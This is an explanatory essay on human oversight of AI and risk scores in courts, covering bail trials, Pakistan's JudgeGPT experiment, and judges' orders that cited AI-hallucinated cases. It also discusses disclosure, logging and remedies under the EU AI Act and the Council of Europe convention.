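Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, using the PSA, the nine-fact pretrial score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or requires cash bail. The researchers decided at random whether the judge would see the PSA in each case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed the early data and found little overall effect on the judges' decisions, but some signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

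The later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), covered 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time, but that their rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. The 70 percent figure overstates the PSA's influence, since judges would often have made the same decision without seeing the recommendation. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, the trial could also have missed a change of two or three percentage points.

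Applying the PSA's recommendations in every case would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, because the court would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved without it. The judges' overrides therefore seem to have been worthwhile here, but most of those in the city Angelova and colleagues studied were not.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Part of the apparent conflict arises because bad overrides are hard to measure. Researchers, like agencies validating a score, cannot observe what detained people would have done if released, which they call the selective labels problem.

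Suppose an algorithm recommends detention for 100 defendants. The judge detains 40 and releases 60, and police later rearrest 12 of the 60, or 20 percent. The court's records don't show how many of the 40 would have been rearrested if released. If half would have been, the judge did well at identifying the riskier defendants. If only 20 percent would have been, the judge did no better than chance.

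Researchers often assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. This presumes that the judge saw nothing that the score left out, which is the point in dispute. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Stevenson and Doleac rely on this assumption in their simulation of full compliance, and they treat that result as tentative.

Angelova and colleagues use the random assignment of cases to judges. Because of it, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and lenient judges release some of the kind of people whom strict judges detain. The later records of those released defendants give an idea of what the strict judges' detainees would have done if released. The method is least informative about defendants whom every judge detains.

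The Wisconsin trial can't count false alarms, but it can compare the number made by judges with and without the PSA, provided that showing judges the score affects defendants only through the judges' decisions. In each half of the trial, some unknown number *N* of people would have behaved on a signature bond, and random assignment makes *N* about the same in both halves. Suppose that 600 of these people received a signature bond from judges without the PSA, and 620 from judges with it. The judges without the PSA then required unnecessary cash from *N* − 600 people and the judges with it from *N* − 620, a difference of about 20 whatever *N* is. Comparing the judges' decisions with the PSA's own recommendations is less direct, because the recommendations alone never set anyone's bail.

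The two studies also tested different things. The trial measured whether showing a recommendation changed the total number of errors, while Angelova and colleagues looked at the quality of judges' departures from the recommendations. An average effect of zero could occur even if a few judges override well and many do not.

The type of recommendation probably matters as well. Albright distinguishes a prediction, which ranks defendants by risk, from a recommendation, which adds a policy choice about how much risk justifies detention. The PSA may rank people reasonably well and still have a cutoff that is too strict for Dane County. In the 2020 analysis, the PSA's recommendations were needlessly severe unless a court gives heavy weight to preventing missed hearings and new crimes. A judge who overrode such a tool to be more lenient would often be right. In the formula, Dane County's tool had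 a high *e*, so its judges had more errors to correct. Another county can't rely on either result without knowing how its own cutoff compares.

### Where officials defer

Judges who see risk scores seem to show little automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found frequent overrides in every careful field study and no evidence that judges use the scores as a shortcut. It also found that Virginia's judges relied on the scores less over time. In one laboratory experiment it covers, people changed their predictions only 7 percent of the time after seeing an algorithm's advice. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a risk score, criticises other research for assuming without evidence that officials follow such tools uncritically.

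US immigration officers behaved differently. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines the tool that advises Immigration and Customs Enforcement on whether to detain people. After 5 June 2017 the tool no longer recommended release for anyone. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its advice to detain, and their supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides. Albright cites a finding that release rates fell by half. Automation bias may explain some of the officers' behavior, but they could also have read the change as an instruction from their agency. Unlike a judge, they had a superior who could overrule them.

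The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers catch discrimination by AI systems. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or had been programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow the advice in both cases, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

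*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) is a case study of lending and hiring decisions made with AI advice. Participants' decisions were less biased by gender when the advice came from a fair system, though their own prejudices still affected their decisions. Changing the tool therefore helped more than having a person check it. In interviews, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

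Overseers who see one application at a time can hardly spot discrimination, and a judge has the same difficulty finding bias in a single draft. But the experiment is weaker evidence about courts than about banks, because judges must give reasons, hear from a losing party who wants to find fault, and have no company to please.

### Judges with a drafting assistant

Deference may be a bigger risk with drafts than with scores. A judge who disagrees with a score of 7 can impose a different sentence, but a judge who discards a draft has to write the judgment. A draft also gives reasons for its result and may propose a figure. Judges are known to be susceptible to anchoring, the pull of a number they have already seen. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible Judgments* describes an experiment in which anchoring affected the decisions of 167 US federal magistrate judges.

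No published experiment appears to have tested whether judges anchor on a language model's draft. In a simple test, a court could take closed deposit cases, give some judges a draft that awards 600 euros and others an otherwise identical draft that awards 400, and compare the final awards. If the two groups' awards differed by 150 euros, three quarters of the gap between the drafts would have remained after review.

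Some judges avoid the problem by deciding the case before AI drafts the ruling. Judge Xavier Rodriguez in Texas told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that he sometimes does this in areas of law he knows well. The draft can't influence the outcome unless he reopens the question, but it can still influence the reasons he gives. This saves him time on writing but not on reading the file.

The largest experiment with judges comes from Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and searches 128,292 Pakistani judicial opinions and 943 statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups:

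- 1,197 judges received the tool and six 90-minute sessions on how to use it and check its output.
- 180 judges received the tool and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course without receiving the tool.

Access to the tool alone changed little. Judges who took the general course logged in about 10 times and sent 25 prompts, compared with 56 logins and 212 prompts for judges trained to use the tool. That training also led judges to use it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify. In effect, the training lowered *e* by steering judges to tasks where the tool makes fewer serious errors.

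Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In a district where about 20 percent of judges had the tool and the training, the increase was 6.3 percent, or 1,848 cases a year. Judges did not report longer hours, and appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell very slightly. Mehmood and colleagues also used a GPT model to compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. The model chose the later opinion in about 59 percent of pairs for the trained group and 42 percent for the group without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers made the same comparisons blind, and their choices matched the model's 70.6 percent of the time, about as often as they matched each other's.

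The increase in resolved cases is surprisingly large. If the trained judges accounted for all of it, each would have had to resolve about 30 percent more cases while logging in to JudgeGPT roughly three times every two weeks. The estimate compares whole districts, since the court records don't identify individual judges, and covers only one year after the training. The estimate could shrink with more years of data.

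The trial provides weaker evidence on whether the decisions were right. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) notes that the researchers do not report how often the tool hallucinated. They also have no count of the errors the judges caught, so *c* and *f* are unknown. A stable appeal rate is reassuring only if the losing parties could recognise an error and afford to challenge it. The data cover only appeals within the trial courts, and rulings from the higher courts may take years.

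### Law students and a second opinion

Experiments with law students measure quality more directly, because graders can mark the work without knowing who used AI. The earliest, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. The weakest students gained the most in quality, while everyone saved about the same amount of time.

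A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave students Vincent AI, a legal tool that searches a database; OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering; or no AI. According to AI World (2026), productivity rose by 38 to 140 percent on five of the six tasks. Students using Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations in their work as students without AI. OpenAI's o1-preview improved the depth of the analysis but introduced new hallucinations. Both tools are well out of date, so the comparison between types of tool is more useful than the rates.

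Time savings depend on what the reviewer has to do. A judge who can write a deposit judgment in twenty minutes saves no time if an AI draft takes twenty-five minutes to check. Daniel Schwarcz, who worked on both trials, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than producing it directly, or has led to worse results, especially when the lawyer was highly skilled. He thinks newer evidence favours AI.

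A 2026 experiment by Nicholas Bednar, Schwarcz and two colleagues shows how the order of work affects quality. They gave about 100 students at the University of Minnesota a problem from an unfamiliar area of property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the design. Half of the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a memo summarising the law from five sources, and the rest wrote it unaided. Everyone then answered questions and wrote a second memo applying the law to new facts, both without AI. Finally, they all had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

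The students who used AI on the first memo finished it faster and wrote a better one. They also did better when they later applied the law without AI, which the researchers had not expected. Using AI had not stopped them from learning the law, at least over a single sitting. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent.

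The final revision, however, made many of the memos modestly worse. TaxProf Blog summarises the pattern as AI improving weak first drafts and worsening excellent ones. In the formula's terms, the changes corrected errors in weak memos and spoiled parts of strong ones. An experienced judge's own draft is more likely to resemble the strong memos.

That result raises a concern about the EU AI Act's exemption for tools that polish a judge's finished draft. The students could change the substance of their memos, and a court tool used that way would fall outside the exemption. But a tired judge who accepts a rewritten sentence may not notice that its legal meaning has changed.

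### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), he surveys 41 such policies and reasons as follows:

- Governments allow controversial algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
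- The evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect.
- The condition therefore doesn't protect anyone from a flawed algorithm.
- It does make the algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and it lets vendors and agencies blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

The *Loomis* decision fits this pattern closely, because the judge's discretion became the reason for accepting a score with secret weights. Lack of time weakens oversight further. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green gives the example of people who check an email provider's automated decisions and are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

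Green (2021) would make institutions, rather than individuals, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

For the deposit tool, the evidence could come from a trial with known errors. The court would take 1,000 drafts based on closed files, plant mistakes in 100 and have experienced judges check the other 900. Other judges would then review all the drafts, mixed together, under their normal time limits. The results would give *c* and *f* directly. If the reviewers caught half of the mistakes and spoiled 6 percent of the good drafts, they would catch 50 errors and introduce 54, so the review would do more harm than good. Article 14 of the AI Act requires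 the provider to make override possible, but no provision requires a court to show that its judges override well.

Green's claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is open to dispute. Judges do not rubber-stamp the risk scores they see, and a minority in Angelova and colleagues' bail study improved on the algorithm. Judges in Pakistan used their tool differently after nine hours of training. But Green's argument does not require every overseer to be passive. A judge who rejects good advice as readily as bad also fails to provide the protection that human oversight is supposed to offer, and 90 percent of the judges in the bail study did worse than the algorithm they overrode. A court can't easily limit the power to override to the other 10 percent, since every judge has the same authority to decide.

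Another reply is that oversight has purposes other than accuracy. A person can take responsibility for a decision, listen to the defendant and respond to circumstances that a formula leaves out. Virginia's judges did this when they were lenient with the young, though this made prediction somewhat less accurate. Green's argument is compatible with this, because it concerns oversight as a safeguard against faulty tools. But it does mean that a court should say which purpose its judges' review serves, since a judge who is there to show mercy to a 20-year-old can't also be the main check on whether the formula was built properly.

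Green's alternative raises problems for courts. Requiring a legislature to approve the software that judges use would threaten judicial independence. Approval by the judiciary's own governing body would avoid this but would be less democratic than Green wants. Public approval also would not guarantee quality, since voters might welcome a risk score because it is harsh. And the evidence would go out of date whenever the vendor replaced the underlying model, because a new model makes different mistakes, which reviewers may be worse at spotting.

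Green's demand for evidence is easier to defend than his claim about human ability, because the demand doesn't depend on the claim being true everywhere. If judges catch a drafting tool's errors, a court can show this in a test that uses a few hundred closed files and a few days of its judges' time. That effort is harder to justify for a small court that handles a few dozen deposit cases a year, so several courts using the same tool would probably have to share one test.

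## How errors come to light and are corrected

Tests on closed files will miss some errors, which courts then have to correct after issuing a decision. The best publicly documented examples are two US court orders from the summer of 2025. In both cases, lawyers for the losing side spotted the errors, and the judge withdrew the order a day after hearing from them. The judges publicly explained what had gone wrong only after a US senator asked.

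### The Neals and Wingate orders

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that were not in its sources, quoted passages that do not appear in the decisions it cited, and reported that judges had refused to dismiss cases they had dismissed. CorMedix's lawyers listed these errors in a letter on 22 July, according to an inquiry that Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent to Neals (Grassley, 2025). Neals removed the opinion from the docket, the court's public record of the case, and issued a new one on 19 August.

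In his reply, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers and the intern's school both already banned generative AI for research and drafting. Staff then posted an early draft by mistake, before the usual review and citation checks.

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July 2025 that paused a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. His order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the law, and referred to four people who appear nowhere in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The state's lawyers asked him to clarify it, and he replaced it on 23 July with a version dated 20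 July. He called the mistakes "clerical". In October, Wingate (2025) told the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that an unreviewed draft had been posted to the docket.

Neals has since put his ban in writing and tightened his review of drafts. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printout of each cited case from the Westlaw database. Printouts are a good check on invented cases, because Westlaw would have no such case to print. They would not have caught the invented parties, which could be found only by comparing the draft with the case file.

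The ban is the weaker remedy, since Neals already had one and the intern ignored it. Other judges and law professors said in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) that courts would gain more by embracing the technology. By both judges' own accounts, the final review would have stopped the errors whatever their origin.

Both judges also removed the flawed orders from public view, reasoning that people without lawyers might otherwise cite them. Mississippi's lawyers asked Wingate to restore the original to the record and attached a copy to their motion, but he refused. Labeling the original "withdrawn" would have protected those readers and kept the history visible. Neals wrote in a footnote to his new opinion that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but that sentence mentions neither AI nor the errors.

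### A second fake case

Wingate's corrected order still cited a case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Mississippi Today, a local news site, had pointed this out by 28 July 2025, according to *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Wingate's October letter does not mention the citation. By then he had also issued a preliminary injunction, which lasts longer than a restraining order, and had incorporated the corrected order into it by reference, so the citation became part of a second ruling.

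The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit. The appeals judges learned of the *Cousins* citation only at the hearing on 31 August 2026, thirteen months after the news report, according to their opinion, which is quoted at length in *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air. *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, which is a demanding test. Wingate maintained that the errors had not affected his reasoning, but he never explained why the order included material that didn't matter.

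On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, quotes the panel's reason for reassigning it: "an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings". Since the panel also held that Wingate had got the law wrong, the ruling doesn't settle whether an appeals court should overturn a legally sound decision over a fake citation.

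The teachers, students and parents who had won the injunction lost it after fourteen months, though nobody suggested they had caused the errors. They could still ask for a rehearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). If they did not, the law would take effect a week after the deadline for asking.

### Fake cases in orders that lawyers wrote

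Fabricated law can end up in a judgment even if the judge does not use AI. American trial judges often ask the winning side's lawyer to write a proposed order, which the judge then signs or edits. In a race discrimination case against Henry County Schools in Georgia, the plaintiffs' lawyer submitted a draft with at least one hallucinated case, and the trial judge signed it. As in Mississippi, the order also contained other legal mistakes. In June 2026 the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the part of the ruling on federal discrimination claims and told the trial court to apply the proper legal standards. CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* reports that the appeals judges called it "regrettable" that the trial court had missed the errors.

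In 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court heard an appeal from a woman convicted of murder, whose request for a new trial the lower court had refused. The state's lawyer had submitted a proposed order for the lower court to use. Chief Justice Nels Peterson told her that the order refusing the new trial cited at least five cases that do not exist, and that at least five more citations did not support the point in question. She replied that someone had revised the order after she submitted it, and Peterson answered that the same fake cases were in her own earlier brief. *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports the exchange.

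An appeals court may uphold an order that cites invented cases. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a divorced man in California wanted shared custody of the family dog. His ex-wife's lawyer cited two invented cases, and the man's own lawyer, who was responsible for drafting the court's order, copied them into it. He noticed the problem only during the appeal. The other lawyer then insisted that both cases were real and gave further details about them. In March 2026 the California Court of Appeal upheld the order because the man had forfeited the objection by not raising it in time, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026).

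The forfeiture rule sensibly stops parties from saving an objection in case they lose. But it relies on the people least able to look up cases to detect fake ones. A landlord without a lawyer might not know where to search for a precedent, let alone that he must object before the appeal.

The clearest example of a court annulling a judgment because AI wrote its reasoning comes from Argentina. In October 2025 an appeals court in Esquel, in the province of Chubut, found that a judge had left a chatbot's message in a criminal conviction, stating that the rewritten section was ready to copy and paste. The appeals court annulled the conviction because it could not tell whether the reasoning was the judge's own. The annulment did not depend on a fake case, but the use of AI came to light only because the judge forgot to delete the message.

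Similar rulings from appeals courts in EU member states are harder to find. In the nearest well-known case, a Dutch judge in Gelderland decided a dispute between neighbours over shaded solar panels in 2024, and disclosed in the judgment that ChatGPT had helped to estimate the panels' lifespan and the price of electricity. A party who thought these figures were wrong could therefore see which ones to challenge.

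### Discipline of judges

Reassigning a judge's case to another judge is not a disciplinary penalty. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge with the chief judge of the circuit, and a council of judges can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. Only Congress can remove a federal judge. In their letters, Neals and Wingate wrote that they had taken "appropriate action" over the intern and the clerk, and neither mentioned any penalty for himself.

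State judges are easier to discipline. An Oklahoma judge told an investigator from the state's Bureau of Investigation that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases. Dechert describes this as part of a misconduct investigation and reports no outcome.

New York State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill in November 2026 that would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority". The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide how much the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the outcome. Hinchey says the law would be the first of its kind in the country and plans to push for it in the 2027 session, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). Berg (2026), in *NY Bill Takes Aim At Judges' Use Of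 Fake AI Legal Authority*, describes the bill as aimed at reckless conduct, which could lead to sanctions or a referral for possible impeachment.

The bill's phrase refers to statutes and case law that do not exist, so it would probably not cover the invented parties in the Mississippi order. It would probably also miss a real case cited for a rule it does not contain, which can do as much harm. Discipline also gives judges a reason to keep quiet about their errors, because a judge who openly corrects a fake case in last month's order would be reporting their own misconduct. A commission should therefore count prompt correction strongly in the judge's favour.

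### LaPaglia v. Valve

In arbitration, the losing party has few ways to have an error corrected. John LaPaglia, the consumer who accused his arbitrator of relying on ChatGPT, had brought a claim over video game prices against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. Unlike the lawyers in New Jersey and Mississippi, he could not point to a withdrawn order or an admission. Part of his evidence came from ChatGPT, which was shown a passage of the award and answered that the awkward phrasing suggested AI had written it. That is very weak evidence, because chatbots are poor at recognising their own output.

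Better evidence would be hard to get. American courts rarely let a party question an arbitrator about how they reached a decision. The courts also seldom correct arbitrators' mistakes, so a fake citation that would embarrass a trial judge on appeal might not be enough to undo an award.

### Whether the parties learn that the judge used AI

Nearly all the errors above came to light because they left something a reader could check, such as a missing case, a stranger's name or a chatbot's stray remark. A draft that omitted the landlord's best argument would leave no such clue. The landlord would also have to know that the judge had used the tool before he could contest the tool itself, for example by asking whether the court had tested it on handwritten claims.

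| Rule | Who learns of the use | What they learn | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | People about whom a listed high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions | That the system is in use on them | Binding from December 2027 |
| US federal interim guidance | Anyone the judge decides to tell | Whatever the judge decides to say | Advice |
| Judge Sarah Smith's statement | Anyone who reads her standing order | What she uses AI for in general | One judge's commitment |

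Article 26(11) would help the landlord most, because it concerns his own case. But it protects only natural persons, so a property company that owned the flat would have no right to notice. It doesn't specify when the court must tell him, and if the notice arrives with the judgment, he can only appeal. It also depends on the court knowing that AI was used. If the judge pasted the file into a private chatbot account, the staff who send notices would not know to notify him.

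The burglar would be worse off, because for systems used in law enforcement the AI Act refers to the notice rules in the EU directive on data protection in criminal matters. Those rules cover matters such as who processes the data and why, and they let member states delay or restrict this information, for instance to protect an investigation.

Under the federal judiciary's interim guidance, judges and staff should consider whether to disclose AI use and to whom. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts adds that they should weigh disclosure against confidentiality, local rules, ethical duties and the integrity of the judiciary. Two judges in the same courthouse could follow this advice and reach opposite decisions about whether to disclose their use of the same drafting tool.

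Smith, a trial judge in Madison County, Illinois, published her statement in August 2026 as an addition to a standing order, which sets rules for every case before a judge. According to National Law Review, she treats AI as a "productivity tool" for editing and summarising, and never delegates decisions to it. She mainly uses Westlaw CoCounsel to research the law, organise complex cases and look for weaknesses in her rulings. She enters no confidential information. She had already required lawyers to tell their opponents when they use AI to answer written questions, summarise client records or generate evidence, and thought it unfair to expect more of them than of herself.

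Her statement sets limits that lawyers can hold her to, and it may reassure the public. But it does not list the rulings she used AI for, so a party who suspects that an AI summary omitted something would know only that she might have used one.

### The case against disclosure

The oldest objection to disclosing a court's use of AI is the secrecy of deliberations, which French and German law protect. Secrecy lets judges test an idea and abandon it without the parties using it against them. A judge who asked a tool for the best argument in a landlord's favour, and then ruled against him, would not want that request raised on appeal. This is a reason to keep the judge's questions secret, but a bare notice that the court used a drafting tool reveals nothing about what the judge was thinking.

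Another objection is that judges have never had to disclose which clerk wrote a first draft. They sign the judgment and answer for all of it, so the origin of the wording should not matter. The comparison is less convincing when the same software drafts for every judge in a court system. A party who knows which tool was used can check the judgment for that tool's known faults, whereas a clerk's name would give them nothing useful to check.

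Neals raises a more practical difficulty when he distinguishes ChatGPT from research tools with AI functions that users cannot avoid. Both he and Wingate check citations with software that contains AI. If using any such product triggered a notice, every judgment would have one and readers would ignore them. The contradictory answers in the federal survey suggest that judges may also not know what to declare.

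Disclosure could also invite appeals that attack the tool instead of the reasons, or lead judges to use it in secret. Smith hopes that openness will instead reduce the stigma. No evidence yet shows which is more likely.

A rule could answer most of these objections by covering only tools that analyse the facts, propose a result or draft the reasons, which are roughly the ones the AI Act treats as high-risk. The prompts could stay sealed unless an appeals court had a specific reason to look at them. The objection about extra appeals would remain, but a court could measure any increase within a year or two.

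### Logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system performs. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what the log must contain, including the times of each use and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for court tools, so a log for the deposit case might hold the software version, the documents the judge loaded and the unedited draft, or only the times the judge signed in and out.

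Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Six months is short for litigation. If Wingate's chambers had been subject to this rule and had kept its logs only for the minimum period, it could have deleted the record of the July 2025 order in January 2026, seven months before the appeals court heard the case. A court could reasonably conclude that a suitable period runs until the judgment can no longer be appealed. Its contract with the vendor would also have to specify who holds the logs, because a vendor that runs the software on its own servers may control most of them.

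American law is less definite. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. For a disability claim, the missing record could be the question that led a tool to select ten pages of medical notes and skip the rest. Neither Neals nor Wingate mentions keeping the ChatGPT or Perplexity exchanges.

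### Complaints, fines and judicial independence

An appeal corrects one judgment but does not change the tool. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think the Act has been broken can complain about the tool to the national market surveillance authority, which polices AI products. For court and law enforcement systems, Article 74(8) requires this authority to be the data protection authority or a body with similar guarantees of independence.

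Suppose the landlord complains that the drafting tool ignores handwritten evidence. The authority can fine the provider for breaches, order it to fix the fault, and take the tool off the market if the provider does not comply. Giving the authority misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover. The landlord receives none of this money. The authority must take his complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle him to a ruling on it.

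Under Article 74(8), market surveillance must not affect the independence of judicial authorities or interfere with them when they act in their judicial capacity. An official therefore cannot ask the judge why she accepted the 600 euros. This also protects the parties, since a government that could question judges about their use of software would have a new way to pressure them.

The boundary is less clear for evidence that serves both purposes. Logs could show that the tool skipped the handwritten pages, and also that the judge had the draft open for thirty seconds. A court could refuse to hand them over on grounds of independence, and the authority would then have to rely on the provider's records. If the court's own leadership extracted the technical entries and handed over only those, the authority could investigate the fault without supervising the judge, but the Act doesn't prescribe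 such a procedure.

Under Article 26(5), a court that deploys an AI system must immediately inform the provider and the authority if it identifies a serious incident. Serious incidents include malfunctions that lead to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. A series of judgments based on invented precedents could qualify because it affects the right to a fair trial, but a single wrong award probably would not. Without such reports, courts using the same tool could each correct the same fault on appeal without learning that other courts had found it too.

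### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law links remedies to information more directly than the AI Act does. Article 14 requires countries to ensure accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. Countries must ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and, where appropriate, given to the people affected. The information must be enough for them to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed" and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. They must also be able to complain to a competent authority.

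The landlord fits this description because the draft substantially informed the judgment. Under Article 14, a notice that told him only that the court used software would arguably fall short, since he could not build an objection on it. However, the convention does not give him a claim he can take directly to court in every country. It lets each country decide how to carry it out, and it requires remedies only to the extent that the country's existing international obligations require them and its legal system allows them. For private bodies such as arbitration institutions, countries may either apply the convention's provisions or take other suitable measures.

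The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025. Signing alone does not oblige a country to provide the remedies, so anyone relying on the convention has to check that it has since taken effect and that their country has ratified it.
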